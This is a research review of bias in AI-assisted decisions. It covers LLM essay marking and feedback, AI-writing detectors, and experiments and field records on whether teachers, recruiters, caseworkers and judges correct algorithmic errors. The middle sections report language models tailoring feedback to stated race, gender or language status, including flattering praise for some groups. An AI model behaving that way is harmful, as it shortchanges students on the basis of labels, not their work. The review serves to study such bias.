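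Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested whether GPT-4o could infer a writer's gender and native-speaker status from 5,592 essays by US school students. The model guessed gender for only about 8% of the essays, but it guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker for nearly all of them and was right about 82% of the time.

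The model's marks showed almost no gender bias. Among students whose language background it had guessed correctly, its errors were larger for non-native writers than for native ones. But it made its guesses and its marks in separate sessions, and unusual phrasing could make a writer's background easy to guess and their essay hard to mark, so this result doesn't show that the model recognised these students and marked them differently. Only 561 of the writers were non-native, and two-thirds of them wrote on the same topic. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study of GPT-4 by Yancey and others, in which scoring bias didn't vary significantly by gender or first language.

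Comparing the marks given to the same answer in different wordings can isolate the effect of phrasing. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions and reworded each with grammar mistakes, in informal language or in the style of a non-native speaker. One informal maths answer ended "then just divide by 2 and boom x = 4". The researchers told two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, to mark only the content and not to penalise the style. The table shows how many marks out of 10 the reworded essays lost.

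| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming the losses were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, although Qwen took off 0.4 marks for non-native phrasing in maths. (The models gave nearly full marks to most maths answers, which left little room for a difference.)

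So telling a model to ignore style doesn't guarantee that it will. The exact penalties are less certain, because the test had only 20 essay questions and the researchers wrote every version themselves. A few of the lost marks may also have been fair, since an argument can lose some precision when rewritten in slang.

### What is known about dialect

Language models often favour standard English over African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested tended to continue a text in standard American English even when the user had written in African American English. The dialect's grammatical features triggered this most strongly. The tendency may come partly from training, in which developers use *reward models* to score possible answers and steer a language model towards those that score highest.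 *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored mainstream English higher and matched human preferences less well on African American English texts, by 4% on average.

The two studies give schools a good reason to include dialect in their own paired tests, especially in subjects where the marking criteria don't mention standard English. Neither study had a model mark students' work, so they can't show that students lose marks for dialect.

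### Comments that change with the student

A language model can mark a student's work fairly and still give the student worse feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four older models, including GPT-4o, to comment on 600 essays by eighth graders. They then repeated the request with one added sentence about the student, saying, for example, that the student was Black, female or an English language learner.

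Comments on the same essays changed with the label given to the student. Students labelled as English learners got more comments about spelling, verbs and vocabulary, and fewer about evidence and argument. Those labelled as Black got more praise, more encouragement to draw on personal experience, and fewer corrections. GPT-4o advised a student labelled as Asian to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Students labelled as girls got warmer comments, while those labelled as boys got more advice about evidence and reasoning.

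Some of these changes could be good teaching, since an English learner may well want help with verbs. The worry is that the model comments on verbs instead of the argument, and does so because of the label rather than anything in the essay. Too much praise can also do harm, which is easy to overlook because the student is unlikely to complain.

To measure the size of the shifts, Tan and colleagues picked the 20 words most typical of the comments for each label and counted them. These words rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the counted words in comments for English learners, and from 1.0% to 2.9% for Black students. Because the researchers chose the words from the same comments they then counted, the method was bound to produce an increase, and these figures probably overstate the shifts. Calling the student White also slightly increased the words typical of comments to Black students, which suggests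 that any mention of race changes what the model writes.

When the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent. This is fairly reassuring for a teacher who pastes in an essay with a name at the top, but less so for a school whose software automatically gives the model a profile of each student.

Gendered words in an essay can affect a model's feedback even when no label or name indicates the student's gender. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) describes a test in which researchers swapped gendered words in another 600 student essays. In every model, changing male words to female ones altered the feedback more than changing female words to male ones. Stating the student's gender in the prompt changed the feedback only from the GPT and Llama models. The test measured how much the meaning of the feedback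 changed, which doesn't establish that either sex got worse advice.

Evidence that a student's stated background changes *marks* is older. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a paired test by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores when the description of the student's race, social class or school changed. This is weak evidence about current models because ChatGPT 3.5 is old, but the test would be easy to repeat.

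### Behaviour plans

Some teachers also use AI to draft plans for managing a disruptive pupil. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested Google Gemini and MagicSchool, a tool for teachers, by giving them the same prompts with different names (Education Week, 2025). The test covered 50 white and 50 Black students, according to the California School Boards Association's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants*. The plans for Black-coded names were more punitive and less supportive than those for white-coded names (Chalkbeat, *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*, 2025).

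The companies said they couldn't reproduce the result, according to Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans*. Both sides could be right, since the tools may have changed between the tests or the companies may have used different prompts. A hundred students is also a small sample for text that varies from run to run. Publishing the prompts, the dates and all the plans would let others check the result.

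A teacher would find it hard to notice the gap, whatever its size. Each plan may look reasonable alone, and a teacher who requests only one never sees what the tool would have written for a child with another name. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use these tools for behaviour plans, partly because the tools have so little information about the child.

### Detectors of AI writing

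Universities also use software to judge whether a student or an AI wrote an essay. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence of bias in these detectors. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays written by people and found that, on average, the detectors labelled 61% of them AI-generated. The same detectors made few mistakes on essays by US eighth graders. Many detectors look for predictable wording, and people with a smaller English vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

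That was a small test of early detectors, and later work suggests the bias isn't inevitable. Jiang and colleagues (2024), at the testing company ETS, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and found no bias against non-native speakers. But they had plenty of genuine essays of the kind they wanted to check. A general-purpose detector has to handle lab reports, reflective journals and everything else students write, so the ETS result doesn't show that the products universities buy are unbiased.

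Race may also affect whose work is wrongly labeled as AI-generated. Klein (2024) reported a Common Sense Media survey in which 20% of Black teenagers said this had happened to them, compared with 7% of white and 10% of Latino teenagers. The survey relies on teenagers' own accounts and can't distinguish a detector's mistakes from a teacher's suspicions.

When most students are honest, even a low false-flag rate can lead to many false accusations. Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-software company, in August 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so at the company's claimed error rate of 1%, about 750 papers could have been wrongly flagged. Curtin University in Australia decided to disable the same feature from January 2026. Other universities have kept detectors but tell staff not to treat a score as proof.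 This is sensible because an honest student has little evidence to offer beyond drafts and notes.

A university that keeps using an AI detector can test it fairly easily. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so any flag on an essay written before then is almost certainly false. The TOEFL essays that Gayed used date from 2006 and 2007, and a university could use them to measure the rate of false flags for each of 11 first languages. Older essays from the university's own archive would be a better test, because the detector's developers may have trained it on a well-known public collection.

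## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

A university can test an AI detector on old essays because it knows that people wrote them. It can test its staff similarly, by giving them work with a wrong mark and seeing whether they change it. A known mistake placed among a reviewer's cases is called a *seeded error*. Researchers have run tests like this on teachers, recruiters, bankers and members of the public.

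In these experiments reviewers often corrected only part of the error, though they sometimes did the same with bad advice from a person.

### How a seeded-error experiment works

Researchers give reviewers cases with a known answer, attach a wrong recommendation to some of them, and measure how much of the error remains in the final decisions.

Researchers can test different things depending on what they vary at random between reviewers. To test whether people defer to machines more than to other people, they tell half the reviewers that the advice came from software and half that it came from a colleague. To test whether a system's bias gets past reviewers, they give some reviewers biased advice and others fair advice or none. Studies that seem to contradict each other have often made different comparisons. A finding of "no automation bias" may only mean that people followed bad advice from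 software and from colleagues equally often, so the system's false flags could still get past reviewers.

Reviewers also need to see some correct recommendations. Suppose a benefits office tests 200 caseworkers, who each review 20 files, and the recommendation is wrong in four of them. The office tells a random half of the caseworkers that the recommendations come from software. These results are invented:

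| | Told "software" | Told "colleague" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 200 of 400 (50%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Right recommendations overturned | 80 of 1,600 (5%) | 160 of 1,600 (10%) |
| Wrong final decisions | 280 | 320 |

The "software" group caught fewer mistakes but made fewer wrong decisions overall, because it accepted more of the good recommendations. If eight of the 20 recommendations had been wrong and reviewers had behaved the same way, the "software" group would have made 460 wrong decisions and the other group 440. A test that contained only errors would not measure how often reviewers reject good recommendations, so a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

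An office worried about bias should also count corrections separately for each group of claimants. Reviewers who correct 60% of the wrong refusals for one group and 40% for another will add a bias of their own, even if the software makes the same number of mistakes for both.

### A wrong mark of 5 out of 10

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark. In the harsh version, the student had four correct answers and deserved 8; in the lenient version, the student had one and deserved 2.

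The researchers told a random half of the teachers that the mark of 5 came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI grading system, then asked each teacher what mark the work deserved. The researchers had written the examples themselves after checking what sort of mistakes ChatGPT makes. Both errors exaggerate the way language models bunched marks in the Cambridge-led study.

The table shows the average gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3.

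| Proposed mark | Gap, "colleague" | Gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for teachers' age, subject, county and other factors. The raw averages differ by only about 14%. The effect on a single student is small, equivalent to three in ten teachers each leaving the mark one point further from 8.

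The label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient. But the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone doesn't show that teachers treat the two kinds of error differently. An analysis of both versions together provides better evidence, because it found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

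The wrong mark influenced teachers more than the label saying who had proposed it. Teachers had the checklist in front of them, but even when they thought a colleague had proposed the 5, their marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient version. Some may have had decent reasons, such as reluctance to give anyone a 2. The effect of the label stayed much the same when Goulas and colleagues moved the fair mark a point in either direction to test their results.

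### Which teachers deferred, and why

The AI label widened the gap on harsh marks by 0.44 to 0.53 points among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers, and those who rated their own technological skills highly. The effect was small and could have been due to chance among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science teachers, and those less confident with technology.

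The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain, and we can't conclude that enthusiasts make the worst supervisors. There is also evidence against that conclusion. *What is Human in Judgment?* finds that future Army officers were less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public, and argues that training in decision-making and AI can reduce the risk. That is plausible, but cadets aren't randomly assigned to a military academy and may differ from the public in other ways.

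To find out why the label mattered, Goulas and colleagues asked teachers to rate whoever had proposed the 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, intentions and how understandable the reasoning was. They then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. The estimate for ability is the label's effect on perceived ability multiplied by the association between perceived ability and the gap. In the harsh version, this came to 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73%. Responsibility accounted for nearly half, and the two shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. The researchers conclude that teachers let harsh marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable.

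This explanation requires the AI label to raise teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, but the same article reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. The 0.218 is the product of two effects, so it could instead arise if both were negative, meaning that the label lowered teachers' opinion of the grader and teachers with a low opinion left larger gaps. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive.

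The account is more coherent for the lenient marks. Teachers thought less of the AI on all five measures, and those who thought less of the grader corrected it more.

The survey took a median of seven minutes, and no real student's grade depended on it. The right answer was on the screen, so the survey measured teachers' willingness to overrule a mark rather than their ability to spot a subtle mistake. A tired teacher with sixty ambiguous essays to mark might rely on the software more, or trust their own judgement more because they had no checklist. Every proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the teachers who deferred to AI would have been less likely to change correct marks.

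### Fair and discriminatory advice

Researchers can also build a bias into a whole set of recommendations, as the European Commission did in its experiment with hiring and lending professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues used 528 people in Italy and Germany as the "applicants". These people added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict who would perform well. The fair models ignored gender and nationality, while the discriminatory models used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

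Next, 1,411 professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third received fair advice, a third received discriminatory advice and the rest received none. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The screen displayed plus and minus signs for each characteristic, so a recruiter could see that the model had marked someone down for being a woman. The instructions also warned that relying on this model might lead to discrimination.

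Professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They earned no more than professionals without advice, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The Commission's own short summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says that people followed both kinds of advice equally but omits how little they followed either.

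Yet this weak influence changed who got chosen. Without advice, professionals favoured women. With advice from the fair models, that preference disappeared, and with advice from the discriminatory ones, it became a preference for men. The discriminatory models also tilted choices against Italians, while the fair ones did not reduce bias by nationality. A reviewer can reject many recommendations and still pass on a system's bias, because the bias is always in the same direction.

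The German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants from their own country. The preferences they reported beforehand predicted their choices equally well whether they received fair advice, discriminatory advice or no advice. The researchers had worried that even a fair model might help people discriminate more precisely, but they found no evidence that it did. The result also complicates their conclusion that professionals overrode the fair models to suit their own preferences, because the professionals acted on those preferences no more than they would have done without advice.

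Adding up numbers does not closely resemble a real job, and the applicants appeared only as a few lines in a table. Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops, where participants questioned whether software could grade an interview at all. This doubt may partly explain why professionals gave the software's grades so little weight.

### Equally qualified candidates

People followed biased advice much more closely in a recent American experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people online. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the CVs were about equally good, two from White candidates and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so choosing that candidate showed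 that a participant wasn't paying attention.

Participants did the first scenario without help and the rest with simulated recommendations that they thought came from an AI. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied preferences they had measured in three real language models, and for the severe bias, they recommended candidates from only one group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

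| Advice | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People showed no significant racial preference without advice or with balanced advice. They matched moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. The pattern for low-paid jobs was similar.

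Participants who called the recommendations poor still followed them in some conditions. When the advice for well-paid jobs severely favoured non-White candidates, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates. Among people who said the advice was unimportant to them, severe bias that matched common stereotypes shifted choices by only 4 points on average, but severe bias that went against stereotypes shifted them by 49. They may have noticed only the familiar kind of discrimination.

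The candidates were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject a recommendation, and using it to break a tie was fairly sensible. These results therefore don't show that people will override their own judgement to follow a biased system. No single choice was a mistake, and as with the AI-drafted behaviour plans, the bias appears only across many cases. Among the four qualified candidates, the experiment included no seeded error in the strict sense, which would be a recommendation to reject the better candidate.

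That may also explain much of the contrast with the European experiment, where applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so the professionals had more information to use. The European participants had also been warned about discrimination, while the Americans thought the study was about efficiency and whether AI agreed with people. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience protected participants, but few of them were likely to be professional recruiters.

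### Advice that matches a stereotype

A reviewer may follow a system mainly when it confirms what they already believe about a group. This is called *selective adherence*, and it could do harm even if reviewers followed only a minority of the system's recommendations.

The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first study, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm. A second study repeated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and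 the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

The published version, from 2023, adds a third study with 1,345 civil servants, which found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The best-known experiment on selective adherence has therefore found it only among ordinary citizens, not officials. The researchers ran the third study soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. That could be right, but it is an explanation after the fact. The civil servants may have been less prejudiced than the earlier participants, or the second study's result may have been a fluke.

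Evidence from criminal justice is also mixed. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) paid workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk to predict what defendants would do if released before trial, and showed some of the workers a risk score. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports that people who had the score were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a talk about the research at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, adds that seeing scores made people more risk-averse.

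Participants can introduce racial bias even when the score is fair. Suppose the score is ten points higher than a participant's own estimate for both a Black and a White defendant. If the participant raises their estimate by six points for the Black defendant and four for the White one, this creates a two-point gap that an audit of the software would not find.

*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* contrasts Green and Chen's result with a study by Dressel and Farid, who found that race did not influence people's predictions of reoffending. The two results are compatible because Dressel and Farid compared people's predictions with an algorithm's, while Green and Chen studied people who were using an algorithm. Race may affect how people respond to a score even if it doesn't affect the predictions they make on their own.

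### Corrections in the wrong places

Frequent changes to a system's recommendations may not mean that reviewers are catching its errors, because they may be changing the wrong ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people to choose between an algorithm's predictions and those of an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it if they could adjust its recommendations. They also stayed closer to the algorithm's recommendations than to the person's.

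Participants were least likely to intervene when the recommendations were most inaccurate. Letting them adjust the recommendations made the algorithm more popular but the decisions less accurate overall. One online prediction task can't show how common this is, but the result shows why an override rate is a poor measure of supervision unless someone also checks which overrides were right.

### Why reviewers leave errors in place

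The obvious explanation is that reviewers trust the machine's ability, and people's preference for an algorithm over an equally accurate person supports this. But what people say about their trust poorly predicts what they do. The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students, and many of the sceptics in Wilson and colleagues' study followed advice they thought was bad. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness can look like competence, which would explain why the AI label mattered only for harsh marks. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers different information about the grader's past accuracy.

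*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from the first number one sees and adjust too little. It is consistent with the large errors that teachers left in place under both labels. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* argues that some public systems encourage it. In RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, staff see the system's assessment first and then press a button to confirm or change it, without recording their own judgement. Anchoring can't explain the extra deference to AI, though, because the number was 5 under both labels.

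Effort probably matters more in offices than in these experiments. The Greek teachers only had to count the correct answers, and entering one score took no longer than entering another. Wilson and colleagues' participants had more to gain from a shortcut because they had less than a minute per CV. But they all had the same four minutes, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have helped. In RisCanvi's design, by contrast, changing an assessment could easily take more work than confirming it.

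Reviewers may also feel that a bad decision is partly the system's fault, or their employer's. The Greek survey gives this some support, because ratings of the grader's responsibility were one of its two significant pathways for harsh marks. But teachers answered the questions about responsibility and fairness so similarly that the two are hard to separate. In the European interviews, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. A recruiter with that attitude might follow a discriminatory system even without trusting it, if the company seemed to want recruiters to follow the system's advice.

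The evidence is most mixed for the explanation that people follow advice because it agrees with their prior beliefs. The second Dutch study fits this explanation, and Green and Chen's result may too. But the Dutch civil servants showed no sign of this, and in the European experiment people's own preferences had the same influence with or without advice. Wilson and colleagues measured participants' racial stereotypes with a questionnaire and a reaction-time test, and neither helped predict who would follow the biased advice. Their participants followed advice that reversed the usual stereotypes about as readily as advice that confirmed them.

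More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a supervisor who wants to fix the problem needs to know which ones apply. For example, training people to distrust a system won't help much if they already distrust it and follow it anyway.

### What a single session can miss

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a caseworker may use the same system for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 took account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They split the total effect of a tool into two parts:

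total effect = effect of first use + effect of habit

Suppose reviewers who have never used a tool get 80% of cases right, those on their first day with it get 86% right, and those who have used it for months get 78% right. The first-use effect is +6 percentage points, the habit effect is −8, and the total is −2. An evaluator relying on a one-day trial would recommend the tool, even though it makes decisions worse after months of use.

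With repeated use, reviewers may grow complacent or start ignoring a system that raises too many alarms, but they may also learn where it tends to go wrong. The Greek teachers saw only one proposed mark, so their results can't show which of these would happen over a school year.

Working reviewers also have information that participants in the experiments lacked. A judge sees the defendant in court and may have read a long file. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that experiments simplify the information judges have. They conclude from their review that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

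## Examining what reviewers do with scores in real cases

Records from child protection offices and courts cover decisions that trained staff made about real people, using all the information they had and often after months of working with the same tool. Unlike experiments, these records don't come with correct answers against which to check the decisions.

### What an override rate leaves out

In such records, it is easiest to count how often staff override the system's output. In a hypothetical example, two offices each receive 100 flags, half of which are wrong, and each office overrides 30.

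| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overridden | 28 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Right flags overridden | 2 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Override rate | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong flags left in place | 22 | 35 |

Staff in Office B might as well have drawn lots, but the override rate is the same.

Telling the offices apart requires knowing which flags were wrong, which is difficult because the decisions affect the evidence. If a worker closes a report of child neglect without a visit, any neglect may never reach the records. If the worker sends an investigator, the visit may lead to the child's removal, which then looks like proof that the flag was right. The best field studies avoid this problem by randomising who sees a score or by taking advantage of an accident.

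### Allegheny County's screening tool

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports that a child may be at risk. The tool searches county records and scores from 1 to 20 how likely it is that the child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again. Staff then decide whether to investigate, but at the highest scores they need a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

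A team led by Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton compared the staff's decisions with a simulated policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. In their first analysis, the simulated policy investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, while the gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points. The county then sent the team better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran everything and got these investigation rates:

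| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff clearly did not pass on all of the tool's racial gap. The result doesn't depend on the cut-off of 15 either. The tool put 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children in the mandatory category, so investigating only those children would still have produced a gap of 11.7 percentage points.

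But the county never let the tool decide alone, so families there would probably care more about the first two rows. The gap was about the same before the tool arrived. On these figures, staff kept the tool from widening the gap, which is a more modest achievement than the first comparison suggests. Rittenhouse and co-authors, two of whom helped build the tool, are more favourable in a 2026 study. They find that introducing the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in both screening decisions and removals from home.

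It is also unclear whether staff were less accurate than the tool alone. The first analysis found the tool more accurate, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but the analysis of the corrected data found staff more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Both analyses count a decision as accurate if it matches what happened to the child afterwards, which depends partly on the decision itself.

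Staff often told the researchers who sat with them about information the score leaves out. It doesn't account for the new allegation, and staff thought it exaggerated the risk for families who had used many public services. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating the family.

### When the tool displayed the wrong score

For well over a year, a software fault replaced some data about families with zeros, so the Allegheny tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. It would be unethical for researchers to cause such errors deliberately in cases involving real children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses the accident to compare staff decisions with both the score displayed and the correct score.

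Staff decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among children with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Children who belonged in the mandatory category had about the same chance of an investigation even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators opened a case for over half of the underestimated children they visited in the 11–15 range, compared with 15% of the others. Staff therefore seem to have picked out families with real problems.

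Staff compensated less when a family's score was too high, investigating noticeably less often only when the inflated score was at the top of the scale. When the fault wrongly put a child in the mandatory category, staff still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all children shown as mandatory and about 45% for reports overall. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, but staff were better at catching cases the scores had missed than at dismissing false flags.

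This accident was easier to correct than most bias would be, because staff could still look up the right information in the county's own system and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. By contrast, if teachers and neighbours report Black families too readily, both the score and the file will reflect the extra reports, so a worker who checks one against the other will find that they agree.

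### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that covered 4,681 children over 17 months in a large Colorado county. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could look up a score for a random half of families, which ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Using the score was voluntary, and teams wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

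The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which neither the tool nor the social workers had used. Children in the group without scores had an average of 0.21 later hospital visits for injuries. Access to the score reduced this by 0.06, or 29%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 6% to 51%, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Hospital visits for cancer and COVID, which a better choice of investigations shouldn't affect, didn't change.

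Surprisingly, the teams did not carry out more investigations or investigate high-scoring children more often. Anyone who measured only how often the teams agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Access to scores changed which children the teams chose at a given score. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to scores, compared with 6% when it didn't. Teams with scores also wrote more about the new allegation, who had custody and the other children in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summed up the family's history, so teams could focus more on everything else. The teams' notes are consistent with this explanation, but the trial didn't test it separately.

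Without scores, teams in the trial were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average predicted risk than a similar child who wasn't Black. With scores, the two rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had just over 20, so although the direction is plausible, the 60-point figure could easily be due to chance. Across all Black children, the gap roughly halved with scores, but that change was not statistically significant.

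Other studies of child protection give some support to the direction. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, used data from 121 counties in eight states. When agencies adopted risk tools, confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by around 1%, mainly among Black, Hispanic and lower-risk children. (A fall in confirmations could mean less maltreatment or just fewer findings of it.)

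A more recent trial found that scores changed decisions more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised supervisors' access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Access led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and little change for the others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps. Part of the fall in reports may reflect the extra placements, because children who have been removed from home can no longer be neglected there.

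### What caseworkers say when the score comes up

Understanding why a team kept or changed its mind takes more than statistics. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports for an average of 12 minutes each. For some reports, chosen at random, the team looked up a risk score after reaching an initial view.

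If the score confirmed the team's decision, the team moved on, and the researchers never heard anyone question the score. If the score was in the middle of the range, people ignored it. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

When the score differed from the team's own judgment, the team usually found a reason to discount it. Some reasons were good. A child with a long file might already have a social worker, and a score based on old records can't reflect last week's injury. Other reasons were guesses about how the model worked. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model didn't use them. Many caseworkers had little idea how the scores worked, and some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials.

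Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to take unexplained cuts on a child more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about closing an allegation of sexual abuse. Teams had no score for many of the 207 reports, so the two decisions should not be read as a share of that total. But the researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions.

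This is strong evidence against automation bias in that office, at least while the tool was new and the team was being filmed. It doesn't show that the team supervised the tool well, because a team that accepts only the scores it agrees with will make almost the same decisions as a team without a tool, including the same mistakes.

The timing of the score may explain why the Colorado trial found a benefit that would be hard to predict from these recordings. In the trial, someone read out the score after the allegation but before the team deliberated, so it could influence the discussion. In Douglas County, the score usually came after teams had made up their minds.

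### Judges and risk scores

Judges often override risk scores, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when this improves decisions. A judge may override a score because they know something useful that it leaves out, such as whether the defendant showed remorse, or because they are tired or put off by the defendant's manner. The court's records may not show which of these was the reason.

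Kentucky is the clearest case of overrides that widened the racial gap in who stayed in jail before trial. The state adopted a recommended default for bail decisions based on a defendant's risk score. The economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

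According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Kentucky's gap grew partly because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. A gap can grow this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges follow a lenient default 80% of the time in one county and 60% of the time in another. If 80 of 100 white defendants and 20 of 100 Black defendants appear in the first county, and the rest appear in the second, then 76 white defendants and 64 Black defendants get the lenient default. Training individual judges to avoid prejudice wouldn't close that gap. Albright also found a gap within individual judges' decisions, as the same judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

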